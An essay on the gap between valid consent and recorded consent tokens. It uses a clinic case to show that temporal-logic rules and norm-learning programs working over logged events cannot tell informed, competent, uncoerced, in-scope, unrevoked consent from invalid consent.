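# Valid consent and recorded consent: what a "consent given" signal leaves out

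## What consent does and what a record of it shows

Consent is a person's agreement that someone else may do something to them, or with something of theirs, that would otherwise wrong them. Doctors need it before they operate, and researchers need it before they enrol a volunteer. Data protection law also relies on consent, so software now handles much of it. A person clicks a button, a database stores the click, and another program reads the database before it acts.

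The stored click, like a signature or a log entry, is a consent token, meaning any recorded sign of agreement. Whether the person really gave permission is a separate question, which depends on what consent is and does.

### Turning a wrong into a permitted act

Jorgensen Bolinger (2019), in *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent*, starts with the example of borrowing a mug. Taking your mug would wrong you, but the same act wrongs nobody if you have told me I can borrow it. The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd makes this point in a line that Simons, in *Actual, apparent and hypothetical consent in tort law*, calls widely quoted: "Consent turns a trespass into a dinner party; a battery into a handshake". In an example from Renzo (2022), *Defective Normative Powers*, a traveller desperate to reach the airport asks to borrow a car, and the owner, by agreeing, releases the traveller from an obligation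 not to take it. The owner is the consent-giver, the person whose agreement the act needs. The traveller is the consent-receiver, who acts on that agreement, though a consent-receiver can also be an organisation or a piece of software.

Consent removes the owner's own claim against the borrower but leaves other objections standing. Renzo points out that taking a car with the owner's consent might still be wrong if the trip is unimportant and the owner's family has to manage without a car for days. Taking something can also be permissible without consent, since I could take your mug unasked if I needed it to save a life. But where the only question is whether the owner allows it, consent is necessary. Consent also affects bystanders, who have some reason to help you recover a mug I took without asking but none if you lent it to me.

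Valid consent is consent that succeeds in doing this. Philosophers disagree about whether invalid consent is consent at all. John Kleinig holds that it is not, just as an invalid vote is not a vote. Hurtig, in *Consent and Normativity*, instead compares it to an invalid argument, which is still an argument. Hurtig's usage is more convenient because it leaves a word for what a person gives when they say yes but the yes does not count.

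Hurtig also makes a much bolder claim, that consent never changes what is permissible. Suppose someone offers A a facial tattoo that will be expensive, painful, ugly and permanent, and A agrees. If A doesn't realise how heavily the reasons weigh against the tattoo, A lacks relevant knowledge. If A does realise and agrees anyway, A is irrational, and so not competent. Either way, the consent is invalid. If the same reasoning applies to every case, people can validly consent only to what the balance of reasons already favoured, so their consent doesn't affect whether it is permissible.

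This asks far too much of competence. Competence (or capacity) usually means the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time, and people with that ability often make bad decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* discusses the Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion on religious grounds. Doctors treat that patient as fully capable of deciding, and honour the refusal even at the risk of injury. Hurtig grants that nearly everyone, including philosophers, takes valid consent to change what others may do.

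### A state of mind, an act, or both

Ana's clinic wants to send her medical record to a research company. A receptionist gives her a consent form along with several other papers. She signs them all without ever deciding to let anyone have her record. Has she consented?

The answer depends on what consent is, and Wertheimer (2003), in *The ontology of consent*, distinguishes three accounts. On the subjective view, consent is a mental state. Alexander (2014), in *The Ontology of Consent*, identifies it as the state of waiving one's objection to the act, and treats any outward sign only as evidence of that state. On this view, Ana has not consented, and her signature is misleading evidence. The clinic has no permission, although defenders of the view would not blame it for thinking it did. They make an exception for deceit. According to Renzo, people who intentionally mislead others about their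 state of mind forfeit the claim protected by their consent, so if Ana had signed to trap the clinic, she could not complain afterwards.

On the performative view, consent is behaviour, and a person consents by expressing consent in an appropriate way. Ana's signature on a consent form seems to meet that condition, but many defenders of the view also require that the person *intend* to give permission by what they do. *Overview on the metaphysics of consent* (2019), a post on a philosophy research blog, gives an example similar to Ana's case, in which someone signs a contract in a language they don't understand. The signer goes through the motions that people associate with consent without performing the act of consenting.

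The hybrid view requires both the mental state and the outward expression, and Ana has supplied only the expression.

So a signature alone is enough only on the least demanding version of the performative view, but Jorgensen Bolinger makes a good case for giving signatures more weight. Suppose a patient, Arnold, wants an elective operation from a surgeon, Beth. Arnold could sign a form and say that he understands the risks without meaning it. If meaning it is strictly necessary, Beth can never be sure she has permission, and a conscientious surgeon might reasonably decline to operate, leaving Arnold without the surgery he wants. Consent is partly meant to spare Beth the risk of operating without permission, so an apparently sincere signal has to be enough in ordinary cases, just as "I promise" binds people who say it insincerely.

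The proposal has four conditions. It must be public knowledge in the community that the signal means consent, and people who don't want to consent must be able to avoid giving the signal without undue burden. The consent-giver must not have cancelled the signal, and the consent-receiver's own evidence must not undermine it. Ana's clinic might meet these conditions, but it might not if the receptionist watched her sign the whole pile without reading a page.

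Even on this account, a signed form does not itself create consent. In a case that Jorgensen Bolinger calls Mix-up, a nurse hands a doctor a form with what appears to be the patient's signature and says he saw the patient sign. The patient never signed and does not want the surgery. The doctor has excellent reason to go ahead and would be blameless, but would still wrong the patient and owe compensation. Hurtig describes the opposite case, in which a volunteer for a study fills out a consent form that goes missing before it reaches the researcher. Hurtig holds that the volunteer has consented, even though the researcher has no record of it. Someone who thinks consent requires successful communication would have to disagree.

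*The Case for Consent Pluralism* (Keiser, 2022) argues that we need not choose between inward willingness and outward signals, because each removes a different wrong. Willingness removes the wrong of acting against a person's will, and signals remove the wrong of running an unjustified risk of doing so. On that account, Ana's signature may clear the clinic of recklessness even though the clinic still acts against her will.

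### Authorization and effective consent

Bioethicists have described this gap in medicine for decades. *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (Faden and Beauchamp, 1986) distinguishes autonomous authorization from effective consent, and a later encyclopedia entry, *Informed Consent* (Beauchamp and Faden, 1995), restates the distinction. A patient gives an autonomous authorization by intentionally authorizing a professional to do something, with substantial understanding and substantially free of control by others. Effective consent is an approval that satisfies the institution's rules, whatever those rules are.

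Autonomous authorization and effective consent can each occur without the other. A fifteen-year-old may understand an operation and freely authorize it, yet in most places a minor's approval is not legally valid (some jurisdictions make exceptions for "mature minors"). An adult may hear the prescribed explanation, follow none of it and still sign on the correct line. If the hospital's rules require an explanation and a signature, it then has effective consent and a complete file, but not an autonomous authorization.

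Beauchamp and Faden see a need for institutional rules, since hospitals and courts must have a procedure that works for everybody and lets them assess responsibility quickly and fairly. They want autonomous authorization to be the benchmark for judging such rules, but accept that efficiency and the interests of other patients also count. They object to criteria as weak as "the patient signed the form", which make consent so easy to obtain that the term loses its moral significance.

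In a 1982 poll, Louis Harris and Associates asked American physicians what "informed consent" meant to them. Only 26 percent mentioned the patient giving permission or agreeing to treatment, and on a related question only 9 percent mentioned the patient making a choice or stating a preference. Most appear to have thought of consent mainly as the doctor explaining the condition and the plan.

### Five conditions

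What separates a valid yes from an invalid one? Dougherty (2019), in *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment*, takes it as clear that sexual consent must be suitably informed, competent and free from duress, and only then turns to the dispute between mind and behaviour. Even Hurd (1996), in *The Moral Magic of Consent*, who places consent in the mind, adds that the right state of mind lacks moral force if youth, insanity or duress produced it. With two further requirements, that makes five validity conditions:

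- Informed: the consent-giver understands what matters about the act, including its purpose and its main risks.
- Competent: the consent-giver is able to make this decision at this time.
- Uncoerced: nobody has extracted the agreement by threats, undue pressure or manipulation.
- Within scope: the act, its recipient, its purpose and its timing fall inside what the consent-giver agreed to.
- Unrevoked: the consent-giver has not withdrawn the agreement before the act.

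Definitions of "valid consent" in bioethics often stop after the first three conditions, which concern the quality of the agreement. The last two concern whether the agreement covers what the person receiving consent is about to do. If they aren't met, an agreement that satisfies the first three can still fail to permit the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats scope as part of consent itself, because a person always consents to an act under some description. In Hurtig's example, lending you a hammer is not lending you an offensive weapon. On revocation, the Stanford Encyclopedia holds that a substantial medical intervention against a capable patient's present wishes is normally impermissible, even if she had repeatedly agreed to it before changing her mind.

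### Writing events down as a trace

Suppose Ana's clinic has a software agent that sends out medical records, and the agent may send Ana's record to the research company only after she consents. Engineers can write this rule exactly in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order in time. The most common one is linear temporal logic, which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for checking programs.

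*Little Tricky Logic* (2022) illustrates the idea with an elevator. A formula might require that whenever someone presses the call button, the car eventually arrives at that floor. To test one run of the elevator, a checker goes through its sequence of states, called a trace, and confirms that an arrival follows every call. Each step of the trace is the set of atomic propositions, or basic statements, that are true at that step. Whether the formula holds depends only on these propositions, not on anything else about the elevator.

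Three atomic propositions, or atoms, are enough for the clinic: *consent*, *revoke* and *share*. A short trace might have *consent* at step 1, nothing at step 2 and *share* at step 3.

The labelling function determines which atoms are true at each step. *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (2024) applies temporal logic to diagrams of a program's states, and it treats an atom as true when the program is in a given state or a variable has a given value. The clinic could do much the same, making *consent* true at the step when a member of staff scans a signed form into the system, *revoke* true when someone logs a withdrawal, and *share* true when the agent transmits the file. The engineers could choose different events for these atoms.

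The rule needs two temporal operators. "Always", written G, means that something holds at every step of the trace. "Since", written S, is introduced in *Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations* (2026) as the past counterpart of "until". *Past-present temporal programs over finite traces* (2023) gives the exact condition. φ S ψ is true at a step if ψ held at that step or an earlier one, and φ has held at every later step up to and including the current one. The classic form of the logic assumes traces that never end, but a clinic's log does end, and *Tempus fugit* (2026) notes that real applications often use a version for finite traces. The difference hardly matters for a rule that only looks backwards from each step, because any violation shows up at a definite point in the log.

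### The rule for Ana's record

With ¬ for "not" and → for "if … then", the clinic's rule is:

G(share → (¬revoke S consent))

In words, this means that whenever the agent shares Ana's record, Ana has consented at that step or earlier and has not revoked her consent since. The results for five short traces are below.

| Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| consent | – | share | share | rule holds |
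| consent | revoke | share | – | broken at step 3 |
| consent | revoke | consent | share | rule holds |
| share | consent | – | – | broken at step 1 |
| – | – | – | – | rule holds |

The rule holds in the last row because an "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. An agent that never shares anything therefore can't break the rule. The rule restricts sharing but doesn't require the agent to share, or even to ask for consent.

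The "since" handles revocation. A simpler rule, G(share → once consent), would use the operator "once", which means "at this step or some earlier one". It would catch the agent in the fourth row but pass the one in the second, where Ana changed her mind before the agent sent the file.

Evaluating the bracketed part takes very little memory. It is true at a step if *consent* is true then, or if it was true one step earlier and *revoke* is false then. So if *consent* and *revoke* are both true at the same step, the bracketed part is true despite the revocation. A system that logs only one event per step avoids this problem.

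*Consent verification monitoring* (2022) describes how Artfelt and colleagues expressed articles of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, in this style. They used first-order temporal logic, a richer language that can refer to particular people and pieces of data.

The clinic's labelling function sets *consent* to true when someone scans Ana's signed form. A scan of the form she signed along with the other papers is enough, so unless she logs a withdrawal, the agent can send her record to the research company without breaking the rule.

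## Why a rule over recorded events cannot tell valid consent from invalid consent

Ana signing a form unread, in a pile of other papers, is only one way an invalid consent can end up in the clinic's log. In each of the six cases below, a staff member scans her signed form on Monday, nobody enters anything on Tuesday, and the agent sends her whole medical record to the research company on Wednesday.

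- Valid: Ana reads the form, understands that a private company will get her whole record, and is happy with that all week.
- Misled: The form names the company, but the receptionist tells Ana that it belongs to the university hospital. She would not have signed for a private company.
- Sedated: Ana signs an hour after a procedure, still too drowsy from the sedative to follow the form.
- Threatened: Ana works at the clinic, and her manager tells her that she will lose her job unless she signs.
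- Blood results only: Ana crosses out "full record" and writes "blood results" before signing. The person at the scanner doesn't notice.
- Withdrawn: Ana signs willingly, but on Tuesday she tells a receptionist that she has changed her mind. The receptionist forgets to enter it.

Only the first history contains valid consent, and each of the others breaks one of the five conditions. Yet with one step per day, all six produce the same trace, with *consent* at step 1, nothing at step 2 and *share* at step 3. The clinic's rule holds in all of them. A longer formula would not separate the first history from the rest either, as a short proof shows.

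### Same labels, same verdict

A history here means everything that happens in a run, including what Ana believes and what the receptionist forgets. Its labels are the atoms that the labelling function assigns at each step. In *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) define a run as satisfying a formula when its sequence of labels satisfies that formula.

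Now take two histories with the same labels at every step. Any formula is true at a given step of one exactly when it is true at that step of the other. To check this, build the formula up from its parts, following the definitions for finite traces in Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*:

1. An atom is true at step i if it belongs to the set of labels at step i. The sets are identical, so the histories agree on every atom.
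2. "Not φ", "φ or ψ" and "if φ then ψ" depend only on whether φ and ψ are true at the same step. If the histories agree on the parts, they agree on the whole.
3. "Next φ" is true at step i if φ is true at step i + 1. "φ until ψ" is true at step i if ψ is true at some step j, at i or later, and φ is true at every step from i up to but not including j. Both depend only on the truth of the parts at particular steps, where the histories already agree.

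"Since" works like "until" but applies to the past instead of the future, and the remaining operators are shorthand for combinations of these. Every formula is built by applying the three clauses finitely many times, so no formula is true in one history and false in the other.

In the clinic example, a rule over recorded events must therefore treat all six histories the same way. It either lets the agent share Ana's record in all of them, including the five in which sharing wrongs her, or stops the agent in all of them, including the one in which she wants the record sent. The rule "never share" is of the second kind.

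The argument applies to any procedure that takes only the trace as input, whether it is a temporal logic formula, a spreadsheet macro or a large neural network, because such a procedure must return the same output for the same trace. A richer logic, with exact times or names of people and files, helps only if the log contains those details and they differ between the histories. Temporal logic can already distinguish any two histories whose labels differ, so the limitation comes entirely from the labels. For example, if *revoke* is true at step 2 in one history and not in the other, the formula "next *revoke*", checked at step 1, separates them.

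### What each condition would add to the trace

The five bad histories call for different repairs, because the missing facts are of different logical types.

| Condition | Broken in | What the trace lacks | Could more entries from the same run settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | Misled | Knowledge: which possibilities Ana can rule out | No |
| Competent | Sedated | A disposition: how Ana would respond to other facts and other forms | No |
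| Uncoerced | Threatened | Untaken alternatives: what would have followed a refusal | No |
| Within scope | Blood results only | Content: what Ana agreed to, to match against what the agent sent | Yes, if the log holds both |
| Unrevoked | Withdrawn | A complete record of events | Yes, if every withdrawal reaches it |

Scope and revocation are easier cases because they depend on events that happened. The clinic could replace the bare atom *consent* with an entry that lists the data, the recipient and the purpose. *Mechanizing Privacy by Design* (Basin, Hublet and colleagues, 2025) does this for purposes. A person consents to a particular purpose, and the rule compares it with the purpose for which a program uses the data. With a similar entry for the type of data, Ana's handwritten "blood results" would no longer match a transfer of her full record, though someone would still have to read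 her handwriting.

The clinic's rule already has the right atom for revocation. If the receptionist had entered Ana's withdrawal, the rule from the previous section would have failed on Wednesday. But a complete record is harder to keep when a system stores copies of its data on several machines. In *EPTL*, Weber, Bieniusa and Poetzsch-Heffter (2017) study systems where each machine applies an operation locally before telling the others, so two events may have no order between them. One example is a permission that an administrator grants and later revokes. If reception enters Ana's withdrawal on one machine while the agent sends her file from another, there may be no single answer to whether she had revoked consent when the file was sent, yet a linear trace forces the engineers to choose one.

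The other three conditions depend on more than the logged run. Formal models usually define knowledge, for example, as truth in every situation that a person can't rule out. A recording of the front desk would capture the receptionist's false statement, and the clinic could forbid such statements. But if Ana had already learned from the newspaper that the company was private and signed anyway, the recording would be the same and she would be informed. Her knowledge depends on which situations she can't rule out, and most of those never happen, so they aren't in the recording.

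Competence is a disposition, like solubility. A sugar lump is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water, but you can't tell that by looking at it dry. Similarly, a drowsy patient who would sign anything and an alert patient who would sign only this form can leave the same signature on it. Telling them apart requires knowing what each would do with a different form, such as one that gives away her house. A record of the sedative dose is useful evidence, but it doesn't measure competence itself, and people differ in how a dose affects them.

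A successful threat leaves little evidence of coercion. If Ana signs, her manager has no reason to dismiss her, so the log never contains a dismissal. There may be no spoken threat to record either, since Ana can infer that her job is at risk if the last three employees who refused all lost theirs. Whether she agreed freely depends on what would have happened if she had refused, and her log covers only the case in which she agreed.

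Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) argue in *Value Alignment or Misalignment* that an ethical assessment of any agent's conduct has to consider which other actions the agent could have chosen, and why it didn't choose them. A similar limit applies in data protection, where the principle of data minimization tells organisations to collect no more than they need. Basin and colleagues observe that one cannot enforce this principle by watching individual executions. That makes sense, because whether the clinic needed a piece of data depends on how it would have managed without it.

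### Why not add an atom for valid consent?

A logician could fairly complain that the proof holds the labels fixed and then blames the logic for them. Nobody has to use these three atoms. Add a fourth, *valid*, that is true at a step when Ana's consent meets all five conditions for the act at hand, and write:

G(share → valid)

This formula correctly holds in the first history and fails at step 3 in each of the other five. It is also simpler than the clinic's rule, with no "since", *consent* or *revoke*, but only because it leaves more to the labelling function. The clinic's rule kept track of withdrawals. Now the labelling function has to do that, as well as determine what Ana understood and whether she was free to refuse.

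In theory, the labelling function can map any situation to any atoms. In the clinic, it is a program or a person with a checklist, and it works from what the clinic collects, such as scans, clicks and perhaps a recording. If those inputs are the same in the valid history and the threatened one, *valid* gets the same value in both, and the formula gives the same result. The argument about traces therefore applies to the labelling function's inputs too. A new atom separates the histories only if the clinic also learns something new. A doctor who talks to Ana before setting *valid* would probably notice that she is half asleep and might find out that she has the wrong idea about the company, but is less likely to hear about the manager.

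The atom is still worth adding. The threatened history counts as compliance under the old rule, but under the new one it counts as a violation that the clinic failed to detect. That describes what went wrong more accurately and shows where the effort should go.

The engineers might instead define *valid* by other labels, so that a signature, a passed quiz and a day's wait together count as valid consent. Philosophers call a rule that one thing counts as another a constitutive norm. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes an earlier system by Neufeld that applies such norms to the labels of each state an agent visits to determine whether the agent has committed a violation. This is a sensible way to organise the software, but consent that is *valid* by the engineers' definition is only effective consent in Faden and Beauchamp's sense, and the label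 may not match whether Ana actually gave authorization.

The same exchange appears in published work about a robot. In *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018) simulate a care robot that should help a patient once the patient consents, stop when the patient withdraws consent, and not help again until the patient consents again. This norm can be written in one line of temporal logic. At each step the patient sends each of the two signals with probability 0.1, never both at once. The robot's state includes a signal only at the step when it occurs.

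They then try to teach the norm by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that explains observed behaviour. Each of 500 trials used 30 correct demonstrations of 30 steps. In every trial, the resulting robot acted wrongly on 30 to 70 percent of steps, either giving care without consent or withholding care that the patient wanted. In its standard form, the method produces behaviour that depends only on the current state, so the robot cannot remember the last signal, which in most states came earlier.

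The three researchers agree that adding the patient's current consent to the state would fix the example. But they argue that the designers of a general-purpose robot would have to know in advance which facts about the past will matter to a norm that nobody has specified yet, and that knowing this is virtually the same as knowing the norm.

The same reply applies to their own method. Norm inference, as they call it, learns a temporal formula that gives it memory, but somebody must still supply atoms that encode the morally relevant signals. They concede that this assumption "may not be well-founded in reality". It can't fail in the simulation, because they stipulate that the last signal *is* the patient's preference. The simulated patient never misunderstands, signals under pressure or withdraws consent out of earshot, so every consent token is accurate and the method only has to learn timing.

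### Learning the rule from good behaviour

If nobody can write the right labels by hand, perhaps a program could learn the rule from people who handle consent well. The survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) lists two main ways to obtain a temporal specification: people state it directly, or a program learns it from examples of good and possibly bad behaviour.

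Suppose the examples come from the clinic's most careful staff, who share a record only with valid consent. Suppose also, generously, that the program has a perfectly accurate atom for each of the five conditions. Each candidate rule allows the agent to share only after *consent* plus some selection of the five conditions, from none to all. There are 2⁵ = 32 such rules, and all of them hold in every example because all five atoms are true whenever anyone shares. The examples therefore give no reason to prefer the rule with all five conditions to the one that requires only a signature.

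Learning programs usually break such ties by choosing the shortest rule. Fahim and colleagues look for the smallest formula that fits, and Kasenberg and Scheutz penalize a formula for each symbol it contains. Here the shortest rule omits all five conditions.

A similar thing happened in a harmless setting when Kasenberg and Scheutz simulated a cleaning robot that followed the norm "keep vacuuming until the room is clean". Their program searched for short formulas that fitted the robot's behaviour well in three demonstrations, which were identical because nothing in that world is random. In all 20 runs it found "the room is always clean" and "the room will always be clean again at some point" instead of the actual norm. They reasonably remark that these formulas may describe the behaviour better, since they are simpler and lead to identical behaviour. That is good enough for a vacuum cleaner,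 but in the clinic the simple rule and the true one differ in exactly the cases that the demonstrations leave out.

A program can learn something from what people avoid. Kasenberg and Scheutz score a formula by how much better the demonstrator satisfies it than an agent acting at random would. If the program has an atom for competence, and a model of the clinic in which drowsy patients sometimes sign, then the staff's consistent refusal to act on those signatures counts in favour of the stricter rule. But if the staff never hand a form to a drowsy patient, competence never varies, and their behaviour gives no such evidence for the stricter rule.

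Roy and Huang (2026) prove a precise version of this limit in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*. Their program shows traces to a teacher, who accepts or rejects each one, and it picks traces on which the remaining candidate formulas disagree. If it may show only traces that can occur in a given environment, it cannot tell apart two formulas that differ only on traces that cannot occur there. The program is then guaranteed only to find a formula that agrees with the target on the traces that can occur, rather than the target itself.

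*Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication*, also from 2026, describes a network trained on drivers who all obey a hidden norm about entering a crosswalk, then tested with pedestrians standing close to the crosswalk while the light is green. The paper adds a written rule to cover situations that never appear in the training data. The clinic would need to do the same for consent, and someone would already have to know the condition to write the rule.

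### Ten identical traces

Examples of invalid consent help only if their traces differ from those of valid consent. Suppose a reviewer interviews ten of the clinic's patients and finds that seven gave valid consent and three did not. Because all ten traces read *consent*, nothing, *share*, any formula must classify them the same way. A formula that accepts them is correct in seven cases and one that rejects them is correct in three, so no formula over these traces can exceed 70 percent accuracy.

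More data doesn't change this. With 7,000 valid cases and 3,000 invalid ones, the highest possible accuracy is still 70 percent. In general, if the examples are grouped by identical traces, the most that any formula can get right, however long it is, is the number of examples with the more common verdict in each group, summed over all the groups.

The figure also makes the best-scoring formula look better than it is. A rule that reaches 70 percent by approving every transfer misses every patient whom the clinic wronged.

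Fahim and colleagues describe a standard way to handle imperfect examples. The program accepts a formula if the fraction of traces that the formula gets wrong is below a chosen threshold. For the ten patients, the smallest possible fraction is 0.3. With a threshold of 0.3 or less, the program finds no formula, which at least alerts the clinic to a problem. With a higher threshold, it returns a rule that accepts all ten and treats the three real wrongs among them as noise.

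Their own method also allows for errors in the traces. It considers every trace within a fixed number of changes from the recorded one, where one change switches one atom on or off at one step. With three atoms and three steps, there are nine possible single changes, so a limit of one change gives ten candidate traces, including the original. One of the ten has *revoke* at step 2, which is what happened in the withdrawn history. The method can therefore represent the possibility that somebody forgot to log a withdrawal. But it can't identify which history had the unlogged withdrawal, because the valid history has the same recorded trace and therefore the same ten candidates. It also can't represent drowsiness or fear, because the trace has no atoms for either.

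Learning the rule by asking a teacher questions has the same problem. Shown the trace *consent*, nothing, *share*, an honest doctor at the clinic would answer that it depends. Roy and Huang's program needs a yes or a no, and each answer is wrong for some patient. If the doctor judges real cases one by one, the same trace will sooner or later get both verdicts, and then no formula fits. That failure proves that the labels are missing something, but it doesn't identify what. The program can also ask plain questions, such as whether anything required is missing, and the doctor could reply that the patient has to understand the form. But the program turns replies into formulas over the atoms it started with, and understanding isn't among them.

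### What the learners could observe

Programs of this kind do well when they have the right information. Roy and Huang tested theirs on 36 target formulas, with a simulated teacher that judged each trace by evaluating the target on it. When the program compared all the remaining candidates, it identified every target, usually with fewer than seven questions beyond ten initial examples. The trace always determined the teacher's verdict in these tests, but it does not determine the verdict in Ana's case.

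Other experiments also gave the program access to the deciding facts. *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Savarimuthu and colleagues, 2015) used a small part of temporal logic, with rules such as "never go there" or "after this place, go to that one". The program observed other agents moving through a network, had access to the plans available to them, and could detect signals that punished a violation. Even with nearly 2,000 possible norms, it could usually plan routes that complied with the real ones, and it did significantly better when the punishment signals were available. Kasenberg and Scheutz's program had access to every state, action and label, and to the probability that each action would lead to a given new state.

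Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, define a norm as a function that classifies an agent's history of states and actions as compliant or in violation. Their simulated agents learn, for example, not to pick apples on somebody else's territory. They can observe everything the other agents do, and the apples and borders are part of the visible state. A norm that depended on whether the owner had been frightened into giving permission would not be a function of such a history unless the state included that fear.

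The most recent test shows that learning a norm by observation is hard even when every action and violation is visible. In *NormGym* (2026), by Li, Zhang and colleagues, a language model enters a small simulated community, such as a café, that follows one of 50 arbitrary norms about matters like where to queue or which door to use. For 200 steps the model observes the full layout and every agent's actions, and a red X marks anyone who breaks the norm. At least one other agent always breaks it, so the model has a violation to learn from. Afterwards the model has to complete tasks without violations, which the best language model in the study did in 55.3 percent of episodes. Li and colleagues found that models sometimes corrected themselves after being punished but struggled to learn from other agents' mistakes.

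Invalid consent gives a learning program a much weaker signal than an explicit error mark such as a red X. The misled Ana doesn't know that anything is wrong, and if the threatened Ana complains, she could lose the job she signed the form to keep. Neither is likely to protest, and if neither does, a program that learns from protests would count both transfers as examples of good behaviour.

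## Informed and competent: what the person understood and was able to decide

In the history where Ana was misled, the clinic could produce a file containing the form that names the company, the time she signed it and a note that the receptionist went through it with her. The file documents disclosure, which is what the clinic told Ana, but not what she understood. She came away thinking that the company belonged to the university hospital.

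Her consent looks plainly invalid, but philosophers disagree about why. Some think valid consent requires the person to understand a good deal, while others think it requires little more than honest and adequate disclosure.

### Does valid consent require understanding?

Guidelines for medical research usually ask for both disclosure and understanding. *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?* (2021), by the bioethicists Millum and Bromwich, describes what it calls the standard view, that researchers must disclose certain facts because nobody can validly consent without understanding them. One set of international guidelines lists 26 items to disclose in every study and makes researchers responsible for ensuring that participants adequately understand them.

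Many participants in clinical trials misunderstand what they are consenting to. In a survey of American cancer patients in trials, cited by Millum and Bromwich, 29 percent wrongly agreed that their trial's treatment was already proven to be the best for their type of cancer, and another 40 percent were unsure. Nearly two thirds did not recognise that joining a trial carried risks beyond those of standard treatment. If valid consent requires this understanding, as the standard view holds, much of their consent was invalid, and Bromwich (2014) points out that many otherwise unproblematic trials would then be unethical. Patients regularly misunderstand ordinary treatment too, so the same problem arises there.

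Laura Beskow and Kevin Weinfurt asked a panel of experts to agree on what people must understand before they join a biobank, which stores samples for research. The panel then learned that a third of prospective participants didn't understand all of it, even after a review and a second test. On several items, more than 30 percent of the experts were unwilling to exclude people who didn't understand them.

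The experts may just have wanted to keep useful research. Millum and Bromwich have a better argument, which compares two trials of a drug with a serious side effect. In one trial, nobody has discovered the side effect yet, and the researcher lists the known risks and adds that there may be unknown ones. In the other, the researcher knows about the side effect but leaves it out, and otherwise says exactly the same thing. Participants in the two trials understand the same facts, yet only those in the first seem to have given valid consent. The difference must therefore come from what the second researcher did. She controlled the participants' decision by withholding a fact she had reason to think would matter to them.

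Millum and Bromwich therefore separate the requirement to disclose from the requirement to understand. A researcher must disclose a fact if she knows it, has reason to think it relevant to the decision, and judges that the participant would reasonably expect to hear it. The participant has to understand much less: that he is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what he is consenting to.

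Whether a person has consented to a procedure can depend on how they understood the request. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* (Millum and Bromwich, 2018) describes a case in which a doctor asks Vincent whether she may insert a needle into his arm to take a muscle sample. He pictures the thin needle of a blood test, says yes and looks away. The needle is so wide that he would have refused if he had seen it. His "yes" sounds the same whatever he understood, but he has consented to this needle only if he took "needle" to mean any medical needle, not just the blood-test kind.

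In *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020), Dougherty argues that people need to understand more than this. In one example, a medic finds a refugee trapped in a damaged shelter. Moving the refugee carries a 50 percent risk of paralysis. Engineers could move the refugee safely later, but there is a 10 percent chance that the shelter will collapse first and kill the refugee. A beam would hold the roof up but crush the refugee's foot. The medic and the refugee share no language, so the medic mimes lifting, and the refugee gives a thumbs-up.

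The medic has disclosed everything she can. The refugee knows that a thumbs-up means agreement and that the medic is offering to move them, which seems to meet Millum and Bromwich's requirements. Dougherty holds that the thumbs-up still doesn't authorize the move, because the refugee doesn't know about the paralysis or the alternatives. The medic may have to act anyway, but then the refugee's best interests must guide her, as they would if the refugee were unconscious.

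I find it hard to see the thumbs-up as permission to take a 50 percent risk of paralysis, so Dougherty seems to be right about facts that serious.

 

Dougherty's requirement doesn't reinstate all 26 items, though. It covers the major risks and benefits and the main alternatives. People can take responsibility for not knowing lesser facts, either by choosing not to read about them or by accepting a risk whose rough size they know but whose details they can't follow. Researchers must also disclose some facts, such as conflicts of interest, partly so that the public can scrutinize research, and a participant who misses one of those may still consent validly. Whether widespread misunderstanding is a problem therefore depends on which facts people misunderstand.

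Ana could skip a paragraph about how the company stores its files and still give valid consent. But if she signs a pile of papers without deciding to share anything, she doesn't know that she is giving consent, so she fails even Millum and Bromwich's short test.

### Deception

Disclosure is easier to log than understanding, but a log doesn't fully establish disclosure either. The two drug trials could use identical forms even though only one researcher is hiding something. To tell them apart, an auditor needs to find out what each researcher knew. A stored explanation also counts for little if the listener couldn't follow it. As Millum and Bromwich note, a researcher who explains the risks in English to someone she knows speaks only Spanish controls what he learns as surely as if she had said nothing.

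Fraudulent disclosure means withholding or misrepresenting information in a way that undermines consent. One example is a consent form for a lumbar puncture, in which a doctor inserts a needle into the lower back. The form mentions a temporary headache "in rare cases", although up to a third of patients get one. Leaving the headache out also misleads patients, because they expect to hear about common risks. A researcher who hides a risk to spare someone worry still invalidates the consent if the person would have refused had they known.

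If the receptionist lied, the misled Ana's consent is clearly invalid. Suppose instead that he believed the hospital owned the company. Millum and Bromwich hold that even a negligently ignorant researcher is not guilty of fraudulent disclosure, since she can't control anybody by using facts she doesn't have. On their account, Ana's consent would then be invalid only if the company's ownership is part of what she was consenting to. On Dougherty's account, the clinic has a duty to take reasonable steps to put Ana in a good position to decide, and it can't rely on a "yes" that it got by breaching that duty. So if the clinic should have checked who owned the company, her consent is invalid even though nobody lied.

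Millum and Bromwich hold that consent is still valid when a doctor hides a risk the patient already knows about, because the doctor failed to control the decision. The patient still has grounds to complain of disrespect.

Most people outside philosophy seem to judge deception more leniently. In *Commonsense Consent*, Sommers (2020) tested laypeople's intuitions in more than two dozen scenarios, covering areas such as sex, medicine, research, contracts and police searches, and found that most regard consent as compatible with fraud. Sommers also compared deceived agreement with no agreement and with coerced agreement, and concluded that people see deceived agreement as morally transformative, meaning that it changes what others may do. This suggests that they weren't merely using "consent" for any willing "yes", valid or not.

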